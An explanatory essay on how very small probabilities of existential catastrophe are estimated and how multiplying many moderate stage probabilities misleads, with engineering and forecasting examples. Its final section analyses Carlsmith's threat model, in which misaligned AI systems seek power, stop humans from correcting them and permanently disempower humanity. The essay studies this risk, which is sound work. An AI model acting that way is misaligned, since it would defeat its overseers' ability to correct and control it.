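# Very small probabilities of existential catastrophe, and the danger of multiplying many moderate ones

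## What a very small probability claims, and how one is estimated

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an event that permanently destroys most of humanity's future potential. Philosophers, risk analysts and forecasters have estimated the chance of one from asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war, artificial intelligence and other hazards. Their estimates differ widely, and some are very small, one in a million or less. People often reach such a small number by splitting the catastrophe into steps, giving each step a moderate probability and multiplying. Nobody can check the result against past cases, because humans have never gone extinct.

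The definition includes more than extinction because some outcomes that leave people alive would be about as bad. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom grouped permanent severe brain injury and life imprisonment with death as harms to a single person. Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), gives counterparts for humanity, such as a nuclear war that leaves a small remnant living at subsistence permanently, or a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world. Greaves also specifies *premature* extinction, since the heat death of the universe will end humanity in any case. The requirement that the loss be permanent makes forecasts hard to check, because people living under such a regime could not be sure that it would last, and so could not be sure that the catastrophe had happened.

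### One in a hundred and one in a million

Suppose one expert puts the chance of extinction this century at 1 in 100 and another puts it at 1 in 1,000,000. In conversation, both would probably call it "unlikely", but their estimates differ by a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, differs by the same factor. Counting only the roughly eight billion people now alive, the first estimate gives 80 million expected deaths and the second gives 8,000.

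The gap carries over to the value of prevention. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, point out that halving a threat of 1 in 1,000 is worth more than halving one of 1 in 100,000. If the harm is the same, it is worth a hundred times as much. Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), argues that even minute reductions matter, because the loss includes everyone who would otherwise have lived later. With 10<sup>16</sup> future lives at stake, cutting the risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million people. Someone who accepts that argument still has to choose which danger to work on first, and the factor of 10,000 applies to that choice.

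Numbers like these are credences, which are degrees of belief stated as probabilities. Someone who is fairly sure she locked the front door may have a credence of 0.75 that she did, although the door is in fact either locked or unlocked. Bostrom takes the relevant probability of a catastrophe to be roughly the credence that an ideally reasonable observer would have on present evidence. He compares the situation to standing outside a cave that may contain a hungry lion. The cave is unsafe for a person who cannot tell whether the lion is there, even if the cave is empty.

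A credence can also be expressed as odds, which is the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it is not. The woman with the front door has odds of 0.75 to 0.25, or 3 to 1. For ordinary questions, a bet is a decent way to find out what odds a person really believes. Betting doesn't work for human extinction, as *Existential Risks* notes, because nobody who bet that humans would go extinct could collect.

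### Why no frequency will supply the number

An insurer can estimate the chance of a kitchen fire from its own claims files. Nobody can estimate the chance of human extinction this way, because it has not happened, can happen only once, and would leave nobody to record it. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) quotes Carl Sagan's remark that apocalyptic predictions "are not amenable to experimental verification — at least not more than once".

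Our survival so far is some evidence about the risk of extinction. If the yearly risk were a constant *p*, the chance of surviving *N* years would be (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. Over 200,000 years, a round figure for the age of our species, that chance falls below 5 per cent once *p* exceeds about 1 in 67,000 a year, or roughly 1 in 670 a century. Our survival is therefore strong evidence against risks larger than that, but only weak evidence against smaller ones. Lowering the limit to one in a million per century by the same reasoning would take some 300 million years without an extinction.

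For natural hazards, other evidence partly fills this gap. Geologists can date craters and eruptions, and Bostrom concludes from such data and from scientific models that the chance of extinction from natural causes within a century is extremely small. The long record cannot be applied to dangers that people have created, so *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) leaves them out of its estimate. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. Even if they had carried a 1 in 100 chance of ending humanity each year, humanity would still have had a 44 per cent chance of surviving until now. But Bostrom observes that a risk is not negligible just because it is hard to quantify.

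Researchers also dispute whether the natural record misleads. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that observed frequencies systematically understate the rate of any catastrophe that would have removed the observers, because people who look back will find a past in which they survived, whatever the true rate. Thomas (2024) disagrees in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. In Thomas's model, each generation faces some unknown chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and somebody in a late generation tries to infer that chance from the past. If every eruption is fatal, this person is bound to find none in the record. But a late generation is much more likely to exist if eruptions are rare, so its existence is evidence that they are, just as 1,000 tails in a row are evidence that a coin seldom lands heads.

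The opposing intuition comes from cases like fishing with a net that has six-inch holes, where the catch gives the net's owner no evidence about smaller fish. Thomas replies that this depends on how she got the net. If she knows that somebody designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the big holes are good evidence that there are no small fish. Thomas seems to be right, at least in the simplified model, because the fishing-net comparison leaves out the evidence from one's own late arrival. Even so, the reply preserves only the modest limit worked out above.

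Analysts also extend the historical record by counting near misses, or by assuming that deaths from small and large outbreaks follow a single mathematical curve and using it to estimate the probability of the largest ones. Beard and colleagues are wary of such extrapolation because analysts can reach very different probabilities from the same historical data. Estimates made in these ways still depend partly on human judgement.

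### Judging the whole, or splitting it into stages

The simplest method, and a very common one, is to think hard about the outcome and name a number. In Beard and colleagues' review, 45 per cent of the sources, including every source that discussed artificial intelligence, relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, with no direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. The method has merit because a person can weigh considerations that would be awkward to write into any model.

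A single figure does not show the structure of the belief behind it. Suppose two people both put the probability of catastrophe at 5 per cent. One thinks that five conditions must all hold, and gives each of them 55 per cent (0.55 multiplied by itself five times is about 0.05). Her estimate is *conjunctive*. The other sees ten unrelated dangers, each with a half per cent chance of being enough on its own. His estimate is *disjunctive*. A safeguard that reliably blocked one of the five conditions would take her estimate nearly to zero, while removing one of the ten dangers would lower his by only half a percentage point.

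Direct judgements also tend to be unstable near zero. Karger and colleagues report that people give too much weight to a tiny probability when a question draws their attention to it, and too little, or none, otherwise. They also warn that people can rate a whole as less likely than its parts, for example by giving war in the next three years a lower probability than war in one of those years. Ezra Karger, an economist who runs research at the Forecasting Research Institute, says in an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". He still thinks the exercise is worthwhile, because policymakers rely on some estimate of these risks whether or not they state it.

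The alternative is to decompose. The estimator lists the conditions needed for the outcome, which are the *stages* (or premises, if the estimate takes the form of an argument), and judges them one at a time. Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI, for instance, has six. The rule for putting the stages back together is the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

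The upright bar means "given". P(B | A) is a *conditional probability*, the probability of B given that A is true.

A traveller with a connecting flight might multiply probabilities to work out her chance of spending the night at the airport. There is a 1 in 5 chance that her first flight lands late. If it does, there is a 1 in 2 chance that she misses the connection. If her flight is late and she misses the connection, there is a 1 in 2 chance that no later plane has a seat. The product is 1 in 20.

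The chain rule is exact, so any error comes in through the numbers or through the list. Suppose the traveller had asked how often the later planes are full on an ordinary day, and found that it was 1 day in 10. Using that figure for the last stage gives 1 in 100, which is five times too low. The storm that delayed her first flight also stranded everyone else who now wants a seat. This is *dependence* between stages. An estimator who judges each stage in isolation will miss it, and where one bad development makes the next more likely, the product will come out too small. (Where one makes the next less likely, perhaps because people take fright and act, it will come out too large.)

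She may also have left out a route to being stranded. Her first flight could land on time and the airline could cancel the second. If the probability of that is 1 in 50, this route alone is twice as likely as the 1 in 100 she estimated for her total risk. Scott Alexander makes the same point in *On Overconfidence* (2015), an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. Some of his readers had put the probability of human-level AI this century at one in a million. He asked them to consider one roundabout route, in which genetic engineering produces extraordinarily gifted scientists who then solve the problem. If each of those two steps has a probability of 1 per cent, the route has a probability of one in ten thousand, which is a hundred times the readers' estimate for all routes together.

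Engineers keep track of this with fault trees, which work backwards from a failure through "and" gates, where all the causes must occur, and "or" gates, where one is enough. Fault trees help account for paths that might otherwise be forgotten, but only if someone thinks to include them. They help less with dependence between causes, which Beard and colleagues list among the method's weaknesses.

Splitting a problem into parts doesn't make the answer objective either. Several researchers have estimated the chance that influenza experiments could start a pandemic by combining the chance that a laboratory worker catches the virus with the chance that containment then fails. Beard and colleagues found that two of these estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million, even though both used the same simple model of the same risk.

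### Near-certainty that it will not happen

Giving an event a probability of one in a million means being 99.9999 per cent sure that it will not occur, which is a very confident claim even if the small number makes it sound cautious. The odds are 1 to 999,999, and equal confidence that humanity is doomed would be odds of 999,999 to 1. The base-ten logarithms of these odds are about −6 and +6, equally far from even odds at zero. A person who started at even odds would therefore need equally strong evidence to reach either one, roughly twenty independent clues that each doubled the odds in that direction.

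A forecaster's record can show whether such confidence is deserved. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance of rain, it rains about one time in ten. By the same standard, someone who says "one in a million" should be wrong about once in a million such statements. Slate Star Codex illustrates the scale with a book the length of *War and Peace*, which would hold 37,500 predictions at 25 to a page. A million predictions would fill 27 such books. Each would have to be about the next century of science and technology and as difficult as the one about AI, and only one could be wrong.

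That picture is forceful, but it does not rule out all tiny probabilities. The essay itself discusses the lottery. Anyone can write a million sentences of the form "this ticket holder will not win" and make hardly any errors, because the rules of the draw fix how many tickets there are and how many win, so the estimate starts nowhere near even odds. From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* goes further, arguing that many large and complex systems push probabilities towards 0 or 1. Its simple example is a row of coins: the chance that 20 of them all land heads is already below one in a million.

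The one-in-a-million probability of 20 heads in a row assumes that the coins are fair and fall independently. If there is one chance in a thousand that somebody has swapped in a set of two-headed coins, the probability rises to about one in a thousand, almost entirely because of the possible swap. People have good reason to trust the mechanism of a lottery, but nobody has a mechanism that reliable for the next century of technology and politics. Anyone who puts the probability of existential catastrophe at one in a million should therefore explain why they are 99.9999% confident that it won't happen.

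The same demand applies to numbers that look modest. Someone worried about overconfidence may assign a 1 per cent probability to any catastrophe she cannot rule out. If she does this for 200 independent scenarios, her estimates imply an 87 per cent chance that at least one of them will happen.

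## The arithmetic of multiplying many stages

Those 200 estimates of 1 per cent compounded to a total of 87 per cent. In a conjunctive estimate, where every stage has to happen, compounding lowers the total instead. Ten independent stages with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 35 per cent, so an outcome that depends on ten very likely stages will probably not happen. At 0.7 a stage the joint probability is 2.8 per cent, and at 0.5 it is just under 0.1 per cent.

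| Probability of each stage | 5 stages | 10 stages | 20 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 0.7 | 17% | 2.8% | 0.08% |
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

Twenty stages at 0.5 each multiply to one in a million, the same as for the row of 20 coins. People often say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea whether something is true. Someone who says this about all twenty stages ends up almost certain that the outcome won't occur, despite claiming to know nothing about any of them. Her arithmetic is fine if she would still say fifty-fifty about the twentieth stage after learning that the other nineteen had happened, as she would with coins but probably wouldn't with most questions about the future.

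The product also depends heavily on which moderate-sounding probability each stage gets. Over ten stages, lowering every probability from 0.9 to 0.7 cuts the product by a factor of about twelve.

### How errors build up

Errors in a product are easiest to follow in logarithms, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. If the estimate for one stage is too low by a factor of 1.2, its natural logarithm is too low by 0.18, and these errors add up across the stages.

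Suppose each stage estimate is typically off by an amount *s* on this scale. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, because some are too high and others too low. The squares of independent errors add on average, so the typical error of the total over *n* stages is *s*√*n*. If every stage has the same error in the same direction, nothing cancels and the total error is *sn*. For ten stages and an *s* of about 0.18, independent errors typically put the product off by a factor of about 1.8, while a shared error puts it off by a factor of about 6.2.

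The error shared across stages is the dangerous one, and it can be hard to spot. Suppose ten stages each have a true probability of 0.9, but an estimator judges each to be 0.75. The product falls from 35 per cent to 5.6 per cent. A reviewer checking one stage at a time might accept each 0.75 as a fair reading of "quite likely", and so accept a total less than a sixth of the correct one.

Physicists' back-of-the-envelope calculations rely on errors cancelling. To guess the number of piano tuners in Chicago, they multiply rough guesses about the population, the share of households with a piano and so on. If there are nine such guesses, each typically too high or too low by a factor of two, the answer will typically be off by a factor of 8. If all nine were too low by a factor of two, it would be off by a factor of 512. The method works well when the guesses are independent, but a person who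 judges every stage of a catastrophe is likely to err in the same direction each time if she habitually avoids extreme probabilities or already has a conclusion in mind.

Unlike populations or numbers of pianos, probabilities cannot exceed 1. If ten stages each have a true probability of 0.9, an estimator can therefore overstate their product by a factor of at most 2.9, but there is no limit to the factor by which she can understate it. She can overstate the product much more when the stages are unlikely. If ten stages each have a true probability of 0.1 and she judges each to be 0.2, her product is 1,024 times too large. An error of five percentage points also matters much more on an unlikely stage than on a likely one. Raising a stage from 0.90 to 0.95 increases the product by 6 per cent, while raising one from 0.10 to 0.15 increases it by 50 per cent.

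Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, measured this build-up in a language model. The model answered school mathematics or trivia questions in chains of four and stated its confidence in each answer. On single questions, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 16 to 20 percentage points, depending on the set-up. When the researchers multiplied the four confidences to estimate the probability that all four answers were right, the gap grew to between 36 and 53 points. In the set-up they analysed most closely, the product was too high, mainly because the model was overconfident in the separate answers. Multiplying many stages therefore enlarges whatever bias the stage estimates share, so the result can be too high as well as too low.

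### The splitting test

The estimator chooses how many stages to use. One person might describe a route to catastrophe in four steps and another might describe the same route in twelve, but if both are consistent, they should arrive at the same overall probability. An estimator can test an estimate's coherence by splitting one stage into two and judging each part separately, which should leave the product unchanged.

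The traveller from the previous section put her chance of a night at the airport at 1 in 20, based partly on a 1 in 2 chance of missing her connection at the second stage. She misses it if she reaches the gate after the departure time and the plane has not waited for her. Suppose she now considers these two conditions separately, feels unsure about both and gives each 1 in 2. Her chance of missing the connection drops to 1 in 4, and her chance of a night at the airport to 1 in 40, although she has learned nothing. To be consistent with her first answer, the two probabilities must multiply to 1 in 2. She might give 5 in 8 to arriving after the departure time and 4 in 5 to the plane not having waited.

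Longer lists make the problem worse. Someone who gives each of ten stages a probability of 0.7 gets a total of 2.8 per cent. If she splits every stage in two, the twenty new stages must average about 0.84 to keep the same total, and if she divides the route into a hundred stages, they must average 0.965. Many people would find it strange to write 0.965 a hundred times. But if she keeps giving each stage about 0.7, twenty stages bring the total down to 0.08 per cent, only because the list is longer. Anyone who wants an event to look unlikely can write a long list and lower each probability slightly, since each number will seem reasonable on its own. Critics call the mistake the *multiple-stage fallacy*.

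The two halves together must be equivalent to the original stage. If the traveller had replaced "misses the connection" with "there is a long queue at passport control" and "the queue makes her miss the plane", she would have left out every case in which something else delays her. Her total should then fall, because it covers only one way of missing the connection, and she needs to add the other ways back in.

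The test also works in the opposite direction. An estimator who gives two neighbouring stages 0.7 each has implicitly given the pair 0.49. If she then considers the pair as a single question and answers 0.65, at least one of her three numbers has to change, though the test doesn't show which. Passing the test doesn't make an estimate right, since a person can be consistent and still underestimate every probability.

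### Stages that share a cause

The traveller's product was five times too low because she ignored the dependence between her late flight and the full planes. The error can be much larger when many stages share a cause.

Imagine a disaster that happens only if six safeguards all fail. The same institution maintains all six, and nobody outside knows how well it is run. With probability one half it is badly run, and each safeguard then has a 0.9 chance of failing. Otherwise it is well run, and each has a 0.1 chance. Seen from outside, any one safeguard has a 50 per cent chance of failing, since that is the average of 0.9 and 0.1. Multiplying six of these gives 1.6 per cent. But the true probability that all six fail is

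½ × 0.9<sup>6</sup> + ½ × 0.1<sup>6</sup> = 26.6 per cent,

which is seventeen times as large. Nearly all of it comes from the badly run case.

The chain rule gives the right answer here if the estimator updates as she goes. The first safeguard fails with probability 0.5. Its failure is evidence about the institution, which now has a 0.9 chance of being badly run, so the second safeguard fails with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. After two failures she can be almost sure that the institution is badly run, and the remaining four stages have probabilities of 0.89, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.90. These six numbers multiply to 26.6 per cent. They also look odd on paper, because somebody who sees a list of five stages at 0.8 or 0.9 may suspect the estimator of exaggerating. (Uncertainty about a quantity that affects several stages at once has the same effect as uncertainty about the institution.)

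For two stages there is an exact formula. If *A* has probability *p*<sub>1</sub> and *B* has probability *p*<sub>2</sub>, then

P(A and B) = *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + ρ √(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)) √(*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)),

where ρ is the correlation between them. It is zero if the two are independent, positive if they tend to happen together and negative if one tends to exclude the other. The whole term after the plus sign is the *covariance*. For any two of the six safeguards ρ is 0.64, so the covariance is 0.16 and the joint probability is 0.41, where plain multiplication gives 0.25.

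The separate probabilities of the stages only loosely limit the probability that all of them happen. Two events with a probability of one half each could happen together half the time, if both happen when a coin lands heads, or never, if one happens on heads and the other on tails. Multiplying ten separate probabilities of 0.9 gives 35 per cent, but the probability that all ten stages happen could be anything from 0 to 90 per cent. Knowing the correlation between every pair of stages would narrow that range but not give an exact answer, because three or more events can depend on each other in ways that don't show up in pairs.

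For longer chains, Lin and colleagues give a condition that settles the direction of the error. They were studying AI agents, which are language models that carry out a task in a series of actions, and they wanted to know when multiplying an agent's accuracy at each step gives the chance of a run without mistakes. Let *p* be the overall probability that a given step succeeds, *q* the probability that it succeeds when every earlier step has succeeded, and *R* the probability that every earlier step succeeds. Then

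*q* − *p* = ρ √(*p*(1 − *p*)) √((1 − *R*)/*R*),

where ρ is now the correlation between success at this step and a faultless run up to it. By the chain rule, the true joint probability is the product of the *q*s. If ρ is never negative at any step, no *q* is smaller than its *p*, so the product of the separate accuracies cannot be too high, and it is too low as soon as any ρ is positive. The last factor in the formula equals 1 when *R* is one half and 3 when *R* is one tenth. A given correlation therefore opens a wider gap late in a chain, where a faultless run has become rare. The formula applies equally to the six safeguards, if "succeeds" means that the next stage of the disaster happens.

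The researchers then measured the effect in an agent doing chores in a simulated household, with up to 50 steps per task. A built-in planner supplied the number of steps still needed to finish, and a step counted as correct if it did not increase that number. Over 20 steps, the product of the separate accuracies was 0.490, while the measured chance of 20 correct steps in a row was 0.622. Over 50 steps, the figures were 0.139 and 0.274, so the product was about half the true value. Part of the dependence came from a shared cause, much like the institution, because some tasks are harder than others at every step. Across repeated attempts at the same task, a small positive correlation remained (0.035, with an interval that only just excluded zero). It was much stronger under stricter definitions of a correct step. With a second model, the correlation could have been zero under the first, more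 lenient definition, but it was again clearly positive under the stricter ones.

Reliability engineers have a more general version of the result. Lecture slides by Huseby and Dahl for *STK3405*, a University of Oslo course, give it as a pair of bounds for systems whose components are "associated", which means roughly that learning that some components work never makes the others less likely to work. If such a system needs every component to work, its reliability is at least the product of its components' reliabilities.

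All of this reverses if one stage makes the next less likely. An estimator who doesn't know which kind of dependence is stronger can't tell whether her estimate is too high or too low.

Any such product also assumes that a single missing stage prevents the outcome. Lin and colleagues note that an agent can sometimes retry a failed step, and then its chance of finishing the task is no longer the same as its chance of a faultless run. Similarly, a stage of a catastrophe that fails to happen in one decade may happen in the next, in which case its probability has to cover the whole period.

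### Many paths instead of many stages

In a disjunctive estimate any one of several paths is enough. If the paths are independent and have probabilities *q*<sub>1</sub>, *q*<sub>2</sub> and so on, the chance of avoiding all of them is the product of the terms (1 − *q*), so the total risk is

1 − ∏(1 − *q*).

The long product is now the probability of safety, so any error that makes it too small makes the estimated risk too large. If ten paths each have a true probability of 0.1, the chance of avoiding each one is 0.9 and the total risk is 65 per cent. An estimator who judges each path to be 0.25 gets 94 per cent. She has made the same error as the person who wrote 0.75 in place of 0.9, and it raises her odds of catastrophe from about 2 to 1 to about 17 to 1.

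With more paths, smaller overestimates are enough to inflate the total. Fifty paths at 1 per cent each give a total of 39 per cent. If the estimator puts each one at 3 per cent, which is hard to tell apart from 1 per cent by introspection, the total is 78 per cent. The splitting test applies here too. Someone who gives 1 per cent to a pandemic that starts in a laboratory should not give 1 per cent to an accidental release and another 1 per cent to a deliberate one, unless she raises her first figure to about 2 per cent.

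A shared cause has the opposite effect on a disjunctive estimate. Suppose the six safeguards each protect against a separate disaster, so that a single failure is enough. Treating them as independent gives a risk of 98.4 per cent. The true risk is 73.4 per cent, because the failures cluster in the case where the institution is badly run, and if it is well run there is a good chance that all six hold. PTC's *Product Rule*, a page from an engineering-software company's reliability handbook, illustrates both situations with two items that always fail together. If each is 90 per cent reliable, so is a system of the two, whether it needs both or only one. Multiplication would give 81 per cent for the system that needs both, which is too low, and 99 per cent for the system that needs only one, which is too high.

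Disjunctive estimates are still less sensitive to errors than conjunctive ones when every path is unlikely. However the paths depend on each other, the total risk is at least the largest *q* and at most the sum of all of them. Doubling every *q* only doubles that sum, whereas doubling every stage of a ten-stage product multiplies it by 1,024. An estimate that adds up a few unlikely paths can therefore be wrong about each by a factor of two and still give a total of about the right size, while a ten-stage product with the same errors may not. Disjunctive estimates become less reliable when there are many paths, or when the paths are likely enough for the total to approach 1.

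Most real estimates mix the two forms, with several paths that each have several stages. The two biases can then offset each other, but only by luck.

### Multiplying measured stages

Multiplication can still be a good method. Engineers use it to calculate very small probabilities, and in the right conditions it is much better than the alternative.

Suppose an engineer wants to use a computer model to estimate the probability that an earthquake will make a building sway beyond some limit. The engineer could run the model on many random earthquakes and count the failures, but if the true probability is one in a million, a million runs will produce about one failure, far too few for a reliable estimate. In *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation*, Au and Beck (2001) proposed splitting the rare event into a series of more common ones and estimating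 the probability of each by simulation. They tried the method on models of a simple oscillator and of a five-storey building in an earthquake.

The engineer starts with 1,000 random earthquakes and ranks them by how far the building sways. She sets the first threshold at the level that the top 100 exceed, so the first stage has an estimated probability of 0.1. She then needs 1,000 earthquakes that all exceed this threshold. To get them, she starts from those 100 and makes small random changes to each, keeping a change only if the building still sways past the threshold. The changes follow a rule that keeps the sample in line with how likely each kind of earthquake is. She sets the second threshold at the level that the top tenth of these 1,000 exceed, and repeats the process until she reaches the limit she cares about. If that takes six stages of 0.1, the probability of failure is 0.1<sup>6</sup>,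 or one in a million.

*Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* (Zuev, Beck and colleagues, 2011) gives formulas for the error. An estimate of 0.1 from 1,000 independent samples has a typical relative error of 9.5 per cent. If the six stages are also independent, the error of the product is √6 times as large, or about 23 per cent. This is the *s*√*n* rule again, with the independence coming from the sampling. The six stages take about 6,000 runs of the model. Direct sampling would need about 18.5 million runs to reach the same accuracy.

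In practice the error is somewhat larger, because the engineer makes new earthquakes by altering earlier ones, so the new ones resemble the old. Zuev and colleagues tested the method on a problem with a known answer of one in a thousand, using three stages of 1,000 samples. Over 50 repetitions the relative error was 28 per cent, against about 16 per cent for independent samples. If the error grew in the same proportion in the million-to-one case, it would be about 40 per cent. That is still very good for such a small probability, and more runs would reduce the error.

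Even when the probability of each stage is measured, using more stages doesn't always help. A very unlikely stage needs many samples, but splitting it into many likely ones leaves fewer samples for each. Zuev and colleagues found that for a fixed total number of samples, the best probability for each stage is about 0.2, and anything from 0.1 to 0.3 does nearly as well. By their formula, stages of 0.9 would require over six times as many samples as stages of 0.2 for the same accuracy. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) also uses the range from 0.1 to 0.3.

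The method can also go badly wrong. *Estimation of Failure Probabilities via Local Subset Approximations* (2020) points out that the standard version assumes the set of cases past each threshold gradually takes the shape of the set that ends in failure. But a building might have a second way of failing that gives no sign at the lower thresholds. The samples would then all move towards the first kind of failure, and the product would leave out the second. This is the forgotten route from the previous section, and it can occur even when a computer has measured every stage. *Subset sampling method*, from the documentation of the open-source statistics library OpenTURNS, warns that for some problems the estimate does not converge on the true probability, and advises analysts to use what they know about the physics of the system.

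The engineer has three advantages over someone estimating the chance of an existential catastrophe. She measures each stage only on cases that have passed all the earlier ones, so her probabilities are already conditional. Her errors come mostly from sampling, so they tend to cancel, and she can reduce them by running the model for longer. She can also repeat the calculation and see how much the answer varies. Nobody can observe many centuries in which the first three stages of a catastrophe have happened and count how many reach the fourth, so the estimator has to rely on judgment for that probability.

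## A worked case: six premises about power-seeking AI

Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, relied on judgment for every stage when he estimated the risk that AI systems will take power from humanity. His estimate is a good test case because he published his reasons for each number, and many other people later gave their own numbers for the same stages.

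Money, computing power and influence help an AI system pursue almost any objective, and a system that has been switched off can't pursue any. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that a capable system may therefore try to gain power over people and stop them from correcting it if it is *misaligned*, meaning that its objectives differ from those its makers intended. He splits the route to an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability conditional on all the earlier ones being true.

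1. **It becomes possible and affordable to build the dangerous kind of system (65 per cent).** Carlsmith calls these *APS systems*, for "advanced", "planning" and "strategically aware". They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power over people.
2. **There are strong incentives to build them (80 per cent).** His main doubt is that collections of specialised tools might do the same work.
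3. **Safe ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy (40 per cent).** A system counts as safe here if it would not seek power in unintended ways in any situation it actually meets.
4. **Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage in total (65 per cent).** That is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.
5. **The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40 per cent).**
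6. **This loss of power is an existential catastrophe (95 per cent).**

None of the six probabilities is below 40 per cent, but their product is 5.1 per cent. A reader commenting on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that this implies about 95 per cent confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which the reader thought was far too confident.

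Carlsmith himself did not put much weight on the exact figure. Using his low-end and high-end numbers for every premise gave products of about 1 per cent and about 40 per cent. His central estimate also moved between 1 and 10 per cent, depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. Fairly small changes to each premise can produce a range that wide. If all six premises had the same probability, 46 per cent would give a total of 1 per cent, 61 per cent would give roughly Carlsmith's total, and 86 per cent would give 40 per cent.

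In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10 per cent, but he gave no new numbers for the separate premises. Even if he had become certain that APS systems would arrive by 2070 and that people would have strong incentives to build them, his old numbers for the other premises would have given a total of only 9.9 per cent. He must therefore have raised his probability for at least one of the later premises, or given more weight to catastrophes that don't fit the list.

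### Rewording the argument

Carlsmith concedes that his method could be biased in three ways. People may find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so treat the premises as less correlated than they are. They may avoid assigning very high probabilities, which leads to the multiple-stage fallacy. And the conclusion could be true even if some of the premises are false.

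Because of that last possibility, he describes the product as a lower bound. Somebody might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives. A developer might deploy one by accident, even though it did not look attractive, or a system that doesn't meet his definition might seek power. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. The product is a lower bound only if the six numbers are right, and someone who overestimates the probabilities can still get a total that is too high.

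He also replies that using fewer premises is risky too, because a short argument can hide how many things have to happen. As a partial check, he rewrote his argument with three premises: APS systems become possible (65 per cent), safe ones are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones (35 per cent), and the misaligned ones that people deploy cause an existential catastrophe (20 per cent). The product is 4.6 per cent.

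This is a version of the splitting test, and Carlsmith more or less passes it. If he had just given each premise a middling probability, three premises should have produced a much higher overall probability than six. At 61 per cent each, they would have given 23 per cent. But he already knew his six-premise answer, and he admits that he had got used to thinking in those terms. So although the agreement is good evidence that he was consistent, it is poor evidence that someone who started with the three-premise version would have arrived at 5 per cent.

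The two versions are also slightly inconsistent. The shorter one doesn't require strong incentives, so it covers every scenario in the longer one and some others besides. Its total should therefore be at least as large, but it is slightly smaller. Raising the last of its three premises from 20 to about 23 per cent would remove the inconsistency. The difference hardly matters for an estimate this rough, but it shows how hard it is to keep even a short list of premises coherent.

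Carlsmith's other check was to replace each premise with its negation. "It will be possible to build APS systems", at 65 per cent, became "It won't be possible", at 35 per cent. The chance of avoiding catastrophe came out at about 95 per cent, as it had to, because each new number was 100 per cent minus an old one. This rewording could reveal a bias only in somebody who answered both versions separately. Someone who thinks it prudent to doubt any claim might give 40 per cent to both "safe systems will be much harder to build" and "safe systems won't be much harder to build", and would then see that the two answers were inconsistent.

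### Twelve reviewers, and a factor of nearly four million

Twelve reviewers, including philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters, gave their own probabilities. Nine of them gave a number for every premise. The table lists them from the lowest overall probability to the highest, with Carlsmith for comparison.

| Reviewer | APS systems possible | Strong incentives | Safe ones much harder | $1 trillion of damage | Humanity loses power | This is a catastrophe | Stated total |
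|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Anonymous | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| *Joe Carlsmith* | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
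| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

Of the other three, a second anonymous reviewer had a total below 0.001 per cent, and the philosopher David Wallace had 2 per cent. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had over 77 per cent, nearly four million times Thorstad's total.

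Thorstad's figure of about one in five million is so small mainly because of two extreme judgments, not because he multiplied many moderate numbers. He gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that safe systems will be much harder to build, and a 1 in 200 chance that the damage, once it has passed $1 trillion, will grow into a permanent loss of human power. His other four numbers multiply to 4.4 per cent, close to Carlsmith's total for all six, so a critic of Thorstad's total would do best to challenge the two extreme ones. Thorstad wanted a better argument that AI systems with very different objectives would all seek power, and he doubted that a loss of human power would be permanent.

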